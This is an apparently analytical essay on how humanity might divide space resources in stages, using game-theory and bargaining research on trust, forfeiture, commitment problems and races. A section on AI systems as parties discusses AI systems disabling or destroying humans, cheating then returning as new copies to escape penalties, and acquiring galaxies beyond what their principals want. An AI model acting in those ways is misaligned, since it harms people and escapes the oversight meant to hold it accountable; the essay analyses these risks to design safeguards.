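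The argument is stronger when nobody can undo a step, as may be true of settling a star. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In most repeated games, a player punishes a cheat by cooperating less. Here the only punishment is to withhold increases the cheat expected. The players can't jump straight to full cooperation, because they would have no increases left to withhold. Dividing all of space at once would have the same problem if owners could not be dislodged.

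In one of their examples, each player's benefit equals the other's level of cooperation, and each player's cost is half the square of their own level. The best level for both is 1. If the players have a discount factor of 0.8 per round, the best they can do is start at 0.4 and climb towards 0.8 without reaching it. Close to full cooperation, a further joint step adds almost nothing to either player's benefit net of cost, but a player who refuses to take it still avoids a substantial cost.

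When costs and benefits are proportional to contributions, up to a maximum, players contribute nothing if they are too impatient, but can approach the maximum if they are patient enough. Suppose each unit contributed costs the contributor 1 and is worth 0.6 to each player. If the discount factor is two thirds or less, nobody contributes anything. If it is 0.9, each player can contribute 26% of what is still missing in every round, and the total approaches the maximum. A rule that releases a fixed fraction of the remainder produces a path of the same shape. The 26% is close to the 24% in the table only by coincidence, because 26% is the fastest pace at which the players can trust each other, and 24% is the pace that makes future rounds most valuable.

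The model fits disarmament, an example Lockwood and Thomas give, better than it fits handing out galaxies. States in a space agreement might have to scrap launchers or open their factories to inspectors, and could not easily reverse either step. They would have good reason to time these steps to the release of tranches, so that no state gave up its means of reaching other stars before it received anything.

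Small steps don't guarantee that the parties finish. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns contributing to a project and can't recover what they have paid. They may fail to complete a project that would benefit them both. The result is efficient if they make pledges instead, and pay only when the pledges cover the full cost. A space treaty could copy this by imposing no duties until every state able to launch interstellar probes had ratified it. That would protect the first states to ratify, but it would not stop anyone from cheating after the treaty took effect.

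### Partners who might be planning to cheat

So far we have assumed that each party knows what the others want. In practice, a government might not know whether a rival means to keep the agreement or is waiting for a chance to break it. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who are unsure of each other in this way and jointly choose the stakes of their relationship. They start small and raise the stakes over time. A companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, shows that starting small makes cooperation possible between trustworthy partners, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

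The stakes have to rise slowly, though. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, point out that if a manager increases a new worker's responsibilities too quickly, a worker who intends to shirk will behave well until the stakes are high. In their model, one player chooses the stakes in each round, and the other either cooperates or betrays, with betrayal ending the relationship.

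Their set-up implies a speed limit. If a betrayal is worth x times as much as one round of cooperation at the same stakes, a bad partner will betray now instead of waiting a round only if the stakes grow by a factor of less than

(1 − 1/x) / d.

With d = 0.9 and x = 20, the stakes can grow by at most 5.6% a round. However large x is, the limit never exceeds 11%. The proposal to release space in shells 1,000 light-years thick far exceeds this limit. The second shell holds about five times as many stars as the first, so a cheat with this much patience would behave perfectly in the first round. By contrast, releasing a fixed fraction of the remainder makes the first tranche the largest, so the parties take their biggest risk when they know least about one another.

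*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2019) reports a laboratory test of the principle. Pairs of strangers played two rounds in which each could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, and pairs earned most when roughly a third of it was at stake in the first round and the rest in the second. Holding back more made cheating in the second round too tempting. Players who chose the split themselves moved towards the same proportions, and they earned more than players to whom the experimenters had assigned that split. If the result carries over to governments, which is far from certain, they should negotiate the schedule themselves instead of accepting one from a panel of experts.

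Starting small also sacrifices gains when most partners are honest. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, compared a game with three levels of trust to one in which players could trust fully or not at all. In the basic version, a player who trusted nobody earned 24 units. Full trust paid 56 if the partner honoured it and nothing otherwise, while the lowest level of trust paid 32 if honoured and 20 otherwise. Testing a partner at the lowest level therefore risked only 4 units, but it gave up most of the gain from fully trusting an honest one. They ran four pairs of games, and gradual trust raised joint earnings only in the pair where some partners were computers that always cheated and trust brought a fairly low return. In the other three, it made no difference or did harm.

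The case for small early tranches is stronger in space than in the experiments, because waiting loses very little and a mistake could be permanent.

### The last round

Growing tranches use up a fixed stock, which is a serious problem for the whole approach. If the first tranche is 1% of the whole and each is 5.6% larger than the one before, the stock will run out after about 35 rounds, with the largest tranche near the end.

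Suppose everyone knows that the tenth tranche is the last. Nobody will have anything to forfeit afterwards, so in the tenth round each party will grab what it can instead of accepting its share. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't secure an orderly tenth, so the parties will grab in the ninth round too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round. Lockwood and Thomas describe the same unravelling in a joint project with a known end, where the best choice in the final period is to contribute nothing. The version of the *AI 2040* schedule that uses up everything in ten equal tranches has this weakness.

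If each tranche is a tenth of the remainder, another is always due, so there is no last round. In practice, though, 20 billion galaxies can't be divided forever, and after about 225 rounds less than one would be left. The threat of withholding future tranches would weaken well before then if the gain from cheating didn't shrink along with the tranches. Suppose two equal parties have d = 0.9, and either could gain 5% of the original whole by cheating. At first, each expects future tranches worth 21% of the whole. After 14 more rounds this falls below 5%, so the sequence effectively has a last round, and everyone can work out in advance when it will come.

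An uncertain end is another remedy. If there is always a 90% chance that one more round will follow, the parties never know that they are in the last one. They treat the risk as extra impatience and multiply d by 0.9. For patient parties with d = 0.99 and tranches of a tenth, that cuts the value of future rounds from 0.82 of the whole to about 0.40. Losing half of the incentive may be worthwhile if it keeps the agreement from unravelling. Some of the uncertainty may already exist, because nobody knows whether dark energy is weakening, and therefore how many galaxies people will ever be able to reach.

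The designers could also make the final tranches so small that a party would gain little by cheating over them, as in Schelling's string of small payments. That conflicts with the advice to let stakes grow. A compromise would begin with small trial tranches, release larger ones once the parties have a record of cooperation, and then let the tranches shrink. This schedule is only a guess, because it combines lessons from models with different assumptions.

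A bonus at the end might also help. Claimants could hold their earlier tranches provisionally and receive permanent title only after everyone had completed the last round. But this would work only if somebody could evict a claimant who had cheated.

People don't always reason backwards as strictly as the theory requires. Kartal and colleagues cite work by David Kreps and others showing that cooperation can survive in a game with a known end if each player thinks the other might be someone who always reciprocates. A selfish player then has a reason to reciprocate too, for a while. Kartal and colleagues also note that a known end makes it hard to build trust gradually, because the future is worth less each round. In an experiment they describe, employers and workers knew when the game would end, and the successful pairs began with high wages and high effort. A fixed number of tranches might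 therefore sustain cooperation for a long time among parties who already trusted one another, but it would be a poor way to create that trust.

### When forfeiture deters

Someone must be able to keep a cheat out of the next tranche. A company that loses its place in the queue for seabed licences can look for a friendlier regulator, as The Metals Company did when it turned from the International Seabed Authority to the US government. A state with its own interstellar probes could likewise ignore the loss of its legal share and launch them anyway. Forfeiture would most deter claimants who depend on others for launchers, energy or a market for their property. Deterring the strongest states would also require a physical way to block launches.

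The others must also notice the breach. Telser (1987) points out that the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement, which it can do only after discovering the violation. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the expected penalty is halved. Delay also weakens the penalty. For an offence at the edge of the first 1,000-light-year shell, a response from Earth would take 2,000 years. Even someone who discounted the future by 0.1% a year would treat that penalty as about a seventh of its full size.

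Schelling suggests attaching penalties to acts that are easy to see, even if those acts do no harm themselves. For example, someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog could threaten a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. The equivalent in space would be to penalise a state for building an unlicensed launcher, which inspectors in the solar system could find, instead of waiting until the state settles a forbidden star.

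The threat also has to be believable. Excluding a great power from all future tranches could end its trade with everyone else or start a war, so its rivals might prefer to forgive one violation, and it would know this. Schelling discusses the same problem in foreign aid, where cutting off a country entirely hurts both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe. A space agreement could take away 1% of a party's next share for each minor breach. Graduated penalties would also keep a party from breaking the rules in steps each too small to justify expulsion.

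Withholding part of a party's share works as a penalty only if everyone knows what the party would have received otherwise. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Schelling notes that this was not very plausible, because the agency had not fixed the basic amounts and so nobody could have checked whether it had adjusted them. Similarly, if parties renegotiated their shares before every tranche, it could be hard to tell whether a smaller share was a penalty or just the result of bargaining. A published formula for future shares would make the penalty visible.

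The agreement would also need a rule for forfeited shares. Dividing them among the other claimants would give those claimants a reason to carry out the threat, but also to make false accusations. Returning them to the remainder would weaken both motives. If the shares belong to individuals, as in the proposals for equal tickets, the threat of forfeiture might not deter a government from launching an illegal probe, because it might not care much about its citizens' galaxies. Forfeiture could also punish citizens who had no say in the launch. The penalty should fall on whoever made the decision, so governments and companies would probably need something of their own to lose.

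A valuable remainder can also make the first agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled states that bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. When states care more about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, but its terms also matter more, so each state has more reason to hold out for better ones. If the first treaty fixed everyone's share of every later tranche, states that cared enough about the future to be deterred by forfeiture would also have more reason to hold out for larger shares. Equal shares by default would leave less to bargain over, though a state that expected to do better could still refuse to sign.

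The terms may also have to favour whoever can cheat most easily. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies a series of agreements in which one side can commit itself to the current deal and the other can break it. In every efficient series, the terms eventually become the best possible ones for the side that can break the deal, because the promise of later rewards gives that side a reason to cooperate now. In a staged division of space, states that could launch their own probes might receive modest early shares and generous late ones, while states that depended on them would get more at the start and less later. This might keep the peace, but it would be hard to call fair.

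### AI systems as parties to the bargain

Some of the parties might be AI systems with aims of their own. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that under present law humans and such systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did, even though conflict would do great harm to both. The article proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Both sides could then make many small trades, and the value of future trades would give each a reason not to disable or destroy the other.

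Legal rights matter to this repeated-game argument too. Schelling observed that a corporation's right to be sued gives it the power to make promises, because nobody will lend to a borrower they can't take to court. Similarly, an AI system that cannot own anything has no future share to forfeit. If people want the withheld resources to restrain AI systems, they would have to give those systems a claim to a share of them.

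But a share of a tranche comes from a fixed stock, so every galaxy reserved for an AI system is one that people can't have. Trade creates new value in each round, so both sides lose if it stops. *Beyond Control*, a summary of Salib and Goldstein's argument, explains why they distrust rights that give AI systems security only by taking something from humans. The AI systems would expect humans to revoke such rights under pressure, and a small change in the balance of power could end the peace. A promise of galaxies in a thousand years has the same weakness. It would be more believable if breaking it also ended a trade that benefits both sides, so withheld space would probably work best as an addition to trade.

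Trade restrains an AI system only while humans have something it wants to buy. Human work may lose most of its value once machines can do everything more cheaply, but a claim on a galaxy would keep its value even if its owner produced nothing. The claim would be worthless, though, if humans could not keep the AI system out of that galaxy, and at such distances they would almost certainly need other AI systems to do it. Human control of the withheld space would then depend on how reliable those other systems were.

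AI systems could be easier or harder to restrain than people, depending on how long they expect to exist. A system that expected to exist for millions of years might discount the future very little, so even slow releases would give it a strong reason to cooperate. But if it expected its developer to replace it within a year, later releases would give it no reason to cooperate unless it cared about what its successor received.

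An AI system would also lose nothing through forfeiture if it could cheat, delete itself and return as a new copy with a clean record. Hua and Watson describe a model by the economists Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray in which people can leave a partner and start again with someone who knows nothing of their past. Newcomers in that model must begin at a low level of cooperation, so people lose out by starting again. A space agreement could similarly discourage fresh starts by giving new claimants only a small share until they had built up a record, or by making all copies of a system answer for what any one of them did. The first rule would also penalise honest newcomers, including every child born after the agreement, unless it applied only to minds that can be copied.

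## How the first division changes bargaining power in later rounds

The threat of forfeiture works only while the other parties are strong enough to carry it out. A party that does well in the first division may use its gains to grow stronger, and then demand more of the second tranche than it was promised. The others can foresee this when they negotiate the first division, but the party that expects to grow cannot reliably bind itself to the agreed share. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

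### Bargaining over the sources of power

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that redivide the same territory in every round. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. A state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so each concession weakens the state that makes it.

It might seem that such states would fight at once instead of conceding anything. In the model they never do, as long as they can divide territory as finely as they like and small transfers change the odds only slightly. A state with the upper hand takes thin slices, each too small to be worth a war. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the proposer gains

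c(1 − d)²

in each round, where d is the discount per round and c is the other state's cost of fighting, measured against one round's income from all the territory. If c is 1 and d is 0.9, each slice is 1% of the territory. A proposer that began with half would absorb its rival in about 50 rounds.

Fearon finds that when a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's chances, the state with the better start gradually absorbs the other. When it improves them only a little, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal balance. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a small owner could probably keep what it has but might still have little say over the rest.

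Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bargains break down when power shifts a lot in a short time. A weak but rising state may have to make concessions to a stronger rival over many rounds to avoid an attack, but it will stop making them once it is strong enough. A rival that expects this may attack while it still has the advantage.

In Fearon's model, sufficiently patient states can go to war over any sudden jump in their chances of winning, however small. Powell shows that this happens because the losses from war become negligible compared with a very long future. If war instead destroys a fraction D of everything the states could divide, the jump has to be at least D/(1 − D) to guarantee a war. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything would require a jump of 25 percentage points. Factories that build more factories could plausibly shift the chances that much between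 two rounds.

Powell also describes states that fight because keeping the peace costs too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. States that close the remainder for thousands of years would have to pay to guard it throughout, which is an argument for shorter intervals.

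One remedy is to slow the shift in power. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems, and proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. A space agreement could similarly cap how much of the first tranche any party may use before the second round. A rising party might accept this cap while it still needed the others' consent.

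### A small lead over ten rounds

An invented case shows how a lead could build up. Two powers divide ten equal tranches, and the leader gets 55% of the first. Both keep what they already have, but they bargain over each new tranche, and the leader's share of it is

½ + b(s − ½),

where s is the leader's share of everything divided so far. The number b measures how strongly existing holdings affect bargaining power.

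| Tranches divided | Leader's total share, b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 55% | 57.5% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 55% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 51.8% | 55% | 77.5% |

Suppose votes are proportional to holdings and a two-thirds vote can change the release rule. When b is 2, the leader reaches two thirds with the sixth tranche. It could then award itself the remaining four tranches and finish with about 80% of the total. The size of the first lead matters a lot, because a leader that began with 51% would have only 55.5% after all ten rounds.

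Growing tranches make a lead build up faster. If each tranche is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, the leader's total share is always close to its share of the newest tranche. With b at 2, the leader's share would go from 55% to 60%, then 70%, then 90%. Starting small and raising the stakes can help wary partners learn to trust each other, but it also makes each round's result count for more in the next.

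### Outgrowing the others between rounds

The leader can also pull ahead between rounds. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, because AI lets them turn output into more labour. In its simplest version, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has the size

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time t, where k is a constant. If two economies start at 55% and 45% of the total, the larger one has two thirds by the time it has grown 4.5-fold. It has 99% by the time it has grown about 440-fold. The solar system has room for far more growth than that.

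Forethought makes this argument tentatively. The other countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc, so the leader would need more than half of world output at the start. It would also have to stop them from copying its technology, which would take a large and well-coordinated effort. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did all the research. He or she thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

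It takes fewer assumptions to argue that a country could make a brief lead permanent by claiming space resources. Forethought adds that this could happen even if each country claimed resources only in proportion to its economy.

Fixed shares of the first tranche would help, because a country entitled to 55% of the Sun's light could not end up with 99% of it. But the leader could still be far ahead until the others had built enough collectors to use their shares, and that would be the worst time to hold the second round. If energy use doubled every year, people would need the Sun's whole output after 44 years, so a release after 30 years would fall in the middle of the boom. A release after a century would probably come after the others had caught up.

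A post on the Effective Altruism Forum treats the solar system as the second of three stages of competition for the long-term future. In the first stage, one party might win control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. In the second, it might control the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, and in the third, the galaxy. The writer guesses that the first stage will settle about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third.

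The writer expects a short delay to be a large disadvantage in the second stage. In one published plan for building a swarm, 99% of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year mining effort. By the writer's figures, a company's first collectors would multiply about 80-fold in four years. If the company had started with $500 million, a rival that began four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The owner of a swarm could also stop others from leaving, for example by interfering with the lasers that propelled their ships. Someone who took the Sun first would therefore have a better chance of winning the galaxy than someone who went straight to Alpha Centauri.

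Readers of the post questioned whether the contest would get that far. One argued that every country with self-replicating industry would start growing as fast as it could on Earth, because a year's delay would be decisive. The writer replied that a weaker country could still overtake the leader by investing in space first. Another thought Earth had so much room for growth that somebody might gain a decisive lead without leaving it, and the writer agreed that this was possible. A third doubted that anyone could build a swarm in secret when most of the technology needed does not exist yet.

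The second reader raises the most damaging objection to a staged division, which is that if one country could already dictate terms on Earth, it could also dictate the release rule, and no choice of first tranche would restrain it. The choice matters only if several powers are still roughly balanced when they start to divide space.

### The three sizes compared

In that case, a larger first tranche would give the leader little extra room to grow in the first century. Even at almost the speed of light, ships leaving today could reach only about 10,000 stars in 100 years, out of some seven million in the first 1,000-light-year shell. They could not reach another large galaxy for millions of years. Nearly all the early growth would take place around the Sun, whatever the size of the first tranche.

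If the second round came several thousand years later, the shell would give the leader much more room than the solar system alone. The leader's settlements near the boundary would also be closer to the next shell than any ships on Earth, which would help it in bargaining even if it owned no more stars than its rivals. A tenth of the reachable universe contains the most room, but its distant galaxies would add nothing to the leader's strength until somebody reached them.

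A smaller first division leaves more to bargain over later. If people first divide only the solar system, a leader with most of its energy can use that advantage in negotiations over nearly all of the reachable universe. If they first divide a tenth of the reachable universe, the leader can use its advantage only in negotiations over the other 90%. Starting small limits the damage from a bad first division, but it gives whoever grows fastest afterwards influence over more of the universe. Claimants who want to start with the solar system therefore have the strongest reason to agree on later shares in advance.

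### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Countries should find it easiest to agree to share space while nobody knows which of them will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China would each value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have a reason to share.

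Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two powers that each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will end up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, an even chance of winning is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each of them 5,000. More generally, a chance p of winning is worth 10,000^p units. The table applies this formula to other odds.

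| Leader's chance of winning | Worth to the leader (units) | Worth to the other side (units) | Would the leader accept half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | Yes |
| 92% | 4,786 | 2 | Yes, barely |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No |

In the last two rows, both sides would still gain from some deal, but the leader would insist on most of the resources. Overconfidence could rule out a deal. If each side thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. The example also depends on how much the parties value additional resources. Someone who values the billionth galaxy as much as the first gains nothing from swapping a 20% chance of everything for a certain 20%.

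If an agreement leaves the rest of space to be divided later, the parties will bargain over it when they have a much better idea of who is winning. A party that is behind by then will get a worse deal than it could have had at the start. It would be safer to agree now on the shares, or on a formula for them, and leave the dates and permitted uses open until people know more. This would make the first treaty harder to negotiate.

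Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) similarly proposes fixing each country's voting weight in an international AI project in advance, so that no country could take control by multiplying its population. Forethought acknowledges that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate to population. Fixed shares of space would have the same problem. The parties could reduce it by fixing shares for only the next few tranches, or by setting aside part of each tranche for claimants who do not exist yet.

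Early deals also give people less time to reflect. That matters less for an agreement on who gets what fraction than for one on how to use a galaxy, although a bad list of claimants would still be hard to correct. Enforcement is the bigger problem, because the winner could ignore the agreed shares. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow in step, each ready to retaliate against small departures from the agreed balance. It points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union both remained vulnerable. Growth in step would work only if each side could see what the other was building and neither could win outright with a single move. Without growth in step, fixed shares would probably not survive a large change in power.

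### Selling shares between rounds

Even if everyone starts with an equal share, sales could concentrate ownership before the next round. The critic of *AI 2040* who proposed the 1,000-light-year shells cites Russia's voucher privatisation as a warning.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) report in *Privatizing Russia* that no programme existed when Anatoly Chubais took charge of Russia's privatisation agency in October 1991. The government then gave about 144 million people a voucher with a face value of around $25, or $3.6 billion in total. People had until July 1994 to exchange their vouchers for shares in their own employer, bid for other companies at auction or invest in a fund, according to the Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. Boycko and colleagues found the resulting prices of Russian companies remarkably low.

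Resale only partly explains why ownership became concentrated. About 500 investment funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but got only 5.7% of the ownership of the privatised companies, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds*. The funds had to buy at open auctions, while company insiders could buy at closed ones, where shares were much cheaper. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey of 148 funds by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, concluded that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated the companies. Powerful financial groups then emerged from a separate scheme, in which the government sold large oil, metals and telecoms companies between 1995 and 1998. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented the cheap insider sales or the later scheme.

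In space, the insiders would be the companies that already owned launchers and solar collectors. They would know much more about what a claim was worth, and other owners might be unable to use their claims without the insiders. Supyan's *Privatization in Russia* makes a similar criticism of the vouchers, which were formally equal but which people had no effective way to use. Claims on space should therefore come with access to launchers and collectors on fair terms. The claims should also never expire, because a deadline like Russia's would push people to sell before they understood what they had.

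The critic would go further and ban sales altogether. Opponents could object that a ban would block trades that benefit both sides. The critic replies that the law already stops people from selling themselves into slavery, however willingly, and that the resources need not go to waste, because owners could have them mined and the output sent home.

This reply does not cover insurance. Forethought describes two people who don't know whether space will ever be privately owned. One wants to be sure of a comfortable minimum, while the other cares more about owning as much as possible. The cautious one could promise the other some future space resources in return for a guaranteed income if space is never privately owned. Both would be better off, but a complete ban on transfers would make the deal illegal.

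The commenter on *AI 2040* who doubted that many people would sell suggested that some owners would keep their claims in the hope that new life there would worship them. But even a small minority of sellers could matter. If a tenth of eight billion equal owners sold to one buyer, that buyer would have 800 million times as much as anyone else. If votes came with the shares, the buyer would also have a tenth of the votes, which is too few to change a two-thirds rule but enough to make the buyer a valuable ally.

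A partial ban could prevent the worst of this and still allow most useful trades. Owners could sell the income from their current share for a limited period, but not their votes or their rights to later tranches. A buyer could then become very rich between rounds without gaining formal control over the next one.

### Early owners as lobbyists

Rich owners can influence a release without buying anyone's vote. Suppose two powers own all the space resources released so far, and people spend a fixed total on those resources, however much is available. A power that owns 55% of the first tranche earns 55% of that total. If the two powers split an equally large second tranche evenly, its share of the income falls to 52.5%. It gains from the release only if it gets more than 55% of the new tranche. Whoever did best in the first round would have the most to gain from delaying an evenly split second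 round. If demand is growing fast, that owner might welcome a release, but it would still prefer terms that favor it.

Early owners could often protect their advantage without open opposition. They could ask for safety rules that only experienced operators can meet, or for lots too large for newcomers to develop. They could also press the authorities to open the regions next to their own holdings first. One reader of the critic's post expects the rich to obtain laws that formally apply to everyone equally but cost the poor more.

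Governments may accept this even when their countries would gain from a release. Powell shows that a faction in power may take its country to war if winning would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. Similarly, a government that depends on early owners for money or energy could block a release to stay in office.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to resist limits on their power more strongly as it becomes clear who stands to gain from AI, so rules against this kind of lobbying would have to come before the first division. Releasing later tranches automatically in fixed shares would leave lobbyists less to influence, because they would have to change the treaty itself. Early owners would also have much less reason to delay later rounds if the parties promised them the same share of every later tranche as they received of the first, but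 later rounds could then no longer correct an unfair first division.

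## Whether the undivided remainder sets off a race

A small first tranche leaves almost everything for whoever is strongest later. If people divide only the solar system, some 10²¹ stars remain, and a government that doubts the reserve will last has a reason to prepare to seize them. These preparations could do most of the harm, since they might involve weapons, hurried launches and AI systems that nobody has tested properly. They could also start long before anyone breaks the agreement, because one government's precautions can look much like plans to cheat to the others.

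### What rivals would spend

Economists use the word contest for a competition in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning and loses what it spent whatever happens. In the standard model, two rivals want a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If they spend x and y, the first expects to gain

V·x / (x + y) − x.

If one rival spends x and the other spends y to win a prize worth V, an extra unit of spending raises the first rival's expected winnings by V·y/(x + y)², so it stops when that gain falls to 1. Two equal rivals each stop at V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. With n equal rivals, the total is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten would spend 90% of its value.

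In a staged division, the prize for racing is the undivided remainder multiplied by the chance that the reserve fails. If the first tranche is a fraction f of the whole and the reserve fails with probability q, two equal rivals together spend half the prize, or (1 − f)q/2 of the whole.

| First tranche | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system, or stars within 1,000 light-years | 0.5% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
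| A tenth of the reachable universe | 0.45% | 4.5% | 22.5% | 45% |
| Half | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Nine tenths | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Trust in the rule matters much more than which of the proposed sizes is chosen. Dividing a tenth of the universe instead of the solar system cuts the waste by only a tenth, while lowering the chance of failure from 50% to 10% cuts it by four fifths.

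But rivals can't spend more than they own. Two powers that had divided only the solar system would hold about 10⁻²⁰ of the universe between them, and in this model they would put all of it into the race if the chance of failure were above 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If they had divided a tenth of the universe, they would spend everything only if the chance were above 22%. If the first tranche were more than a third, they would keep something back whatever the chance of failure. A race after a small first division could therefore waste everything people owned, though that would be very little of the universe.

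A larger share on paper would not help much at first, because nearly all the resources the rivals could use would still be around the Sun.

Lopsided races waste less. If each unit that one side spends does as much as four units from the other, each side spends 0.16V, compared with 0.25V when they are evenly matched. The weaker side spends less because it has less hope of winning, and the stronger side because it needs less effort to stay ahead. The waste is therefore greatest between well-matched powers, which are also the most likely to agree to a staged division.

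### Would people with a share still want more?

The threshold of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ is absurd as a prediction of behavior. It comes from assuming that people value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. Economists more often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of someone's resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. If satisfaction is measured as the natural logarithm of resources, a tenfold increase adds 2.3 units.

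Going from today's energy use to an equal share of the Sun multiplies each person's resources by at least 2 × 10¹³, which adds about 31 units. An equal share of the reachable universe adds about 48 more, or 46 if people count starlight instead of stars. More than half of the possible gain is therefore outside the solar system.

If a person gambled to get the rest, success would bring them an equal share of everything and failure would return them to today's energy use. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of failure they would accept.

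| First tranche | Gain from an equal share of it | Further gain from an equal share of everything | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 31 | 48 | 61% |
| Stars within 1,000 light-years | 47 | 33 | 41% |
| A tenth of the reachable universe | 77 | 2.3 | 3% |

A good argument for a large first tranche is that someone who already owns a quarter of a galaxy has little reason to risk it for ten times as much, while someone with only a slice of the Sun might accept worse than even odds. The argument assumes that people feel rich because they own galaxies they can't reach for millions of years. If they count only what they can use in the next century, a tenth of the universe is worth hardly more to them than the solar system.

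Only people whose wants reach a ceiling would have almost nothing to gain from racing for the remainder. Suppose someone's satisfaction is R/(R + k), where R is their power supply and k is the amount all of humanity uses today. An equal share of the Sun is about 2,500 times k, which would leave them 99.96% satisfied. The rest of the universe could add only 0.04 percentage points, so they would not accept more than about a 0.04% chance of losing what they had to get it.

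### Wants with a ceiling and wants without one

The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a future that relies on such ceilings. It separates ordinary wants, such as raising children and being admired by friends, from exotic ones, such as maximising the total wellbeing in the universe. Ordinary wants need only a modest amount of matter near Earth. Exotic wants grow with the resources available, and distant galaxies serve them as well as nearby ones. People could therefore divide space by distance, using the region near Earth for ordinary wants and the rest for exotic ones.

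In an example from the essay, one side values nearby resources 100 times as much as distant ones, and the other has the opposite preference. Each gets 50.5 points if they split both kinds equally, and 100 if each takes the kind it prefers. People with ordinary wants would then have no reason to race for the remainder, but people with different exotic wants could still race one another.

*Stratified Utopia* gives this outcome a probability of only about 5%, the product of four estimates: a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that both kinds of wants have similar influence, a 45% chance that those wants still differ by then, and a 30% chance that the arrangement lasts.

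Status is one reason the wants might overlap. Someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours will want more whenever the neighbours get more. The essay argues that people show off wealth by its price, and that nearby land would cost far more per ton than distant stars. It also argues that rivals have a reason to call off a contest for rank, since it leaves nobody better off overall. The first argument is plausible, but the second is weaker here because it relies on rivals keeping an agreement not to race, and it is unclear whether they would.

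AI could also seek unlimited resources on behalf of people with modest wants. In the essay's example, a person tells an AI system to make as much money as possible. The person might be happy with a house and a garden, but the system would try to acquire galaxies.

Staying alive may be the most important case, if lifespans rise with energy as the critic of *AI 2040* argues. If someone could store their share of the Sun's remaining output, it would cover one person's present energy use for about 10²³ years. An equal share of everything would cover it for about 10⁴⁴ years. A person who values every year equally would want the extra years as badly as a dying patient wants a cure. Most people probably don't value years equally over such long spans, but they may start to when they can actually get the extra years.

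A race also needs only two determined competitors. If 99% of people were content with their slice of the Sun, the other 1% could still compete for the remainder. The majority could not safely ignore them, because a neighbour with a hundred billion stars would be dangerous even to people who wanted nothing more. A ceiling on wants therefore removes greed as a motive for racing, but people could still race out of fear of their neighbours.

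### A race between the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how settlers would behave if nobody enforced ownership of empty stars and the first to arrive kept them. Some settlers would prefer to stay and enjoy what they had, but those who spread fastest would come to dominate the frontier. Each frontier colony would grow rapidly and then put its wealth into new probes, of which on average only one would survive to found another colony.

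This outcome depends on a lack of coordination. Hanson (2008) concludes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Settlers may also have reason to wait. In two cases of the 1998 model, settlers whose preferences fit the race would not leave home until growth there had slowed, so they might do better to stay in a solar system whose industry still doubled every year.

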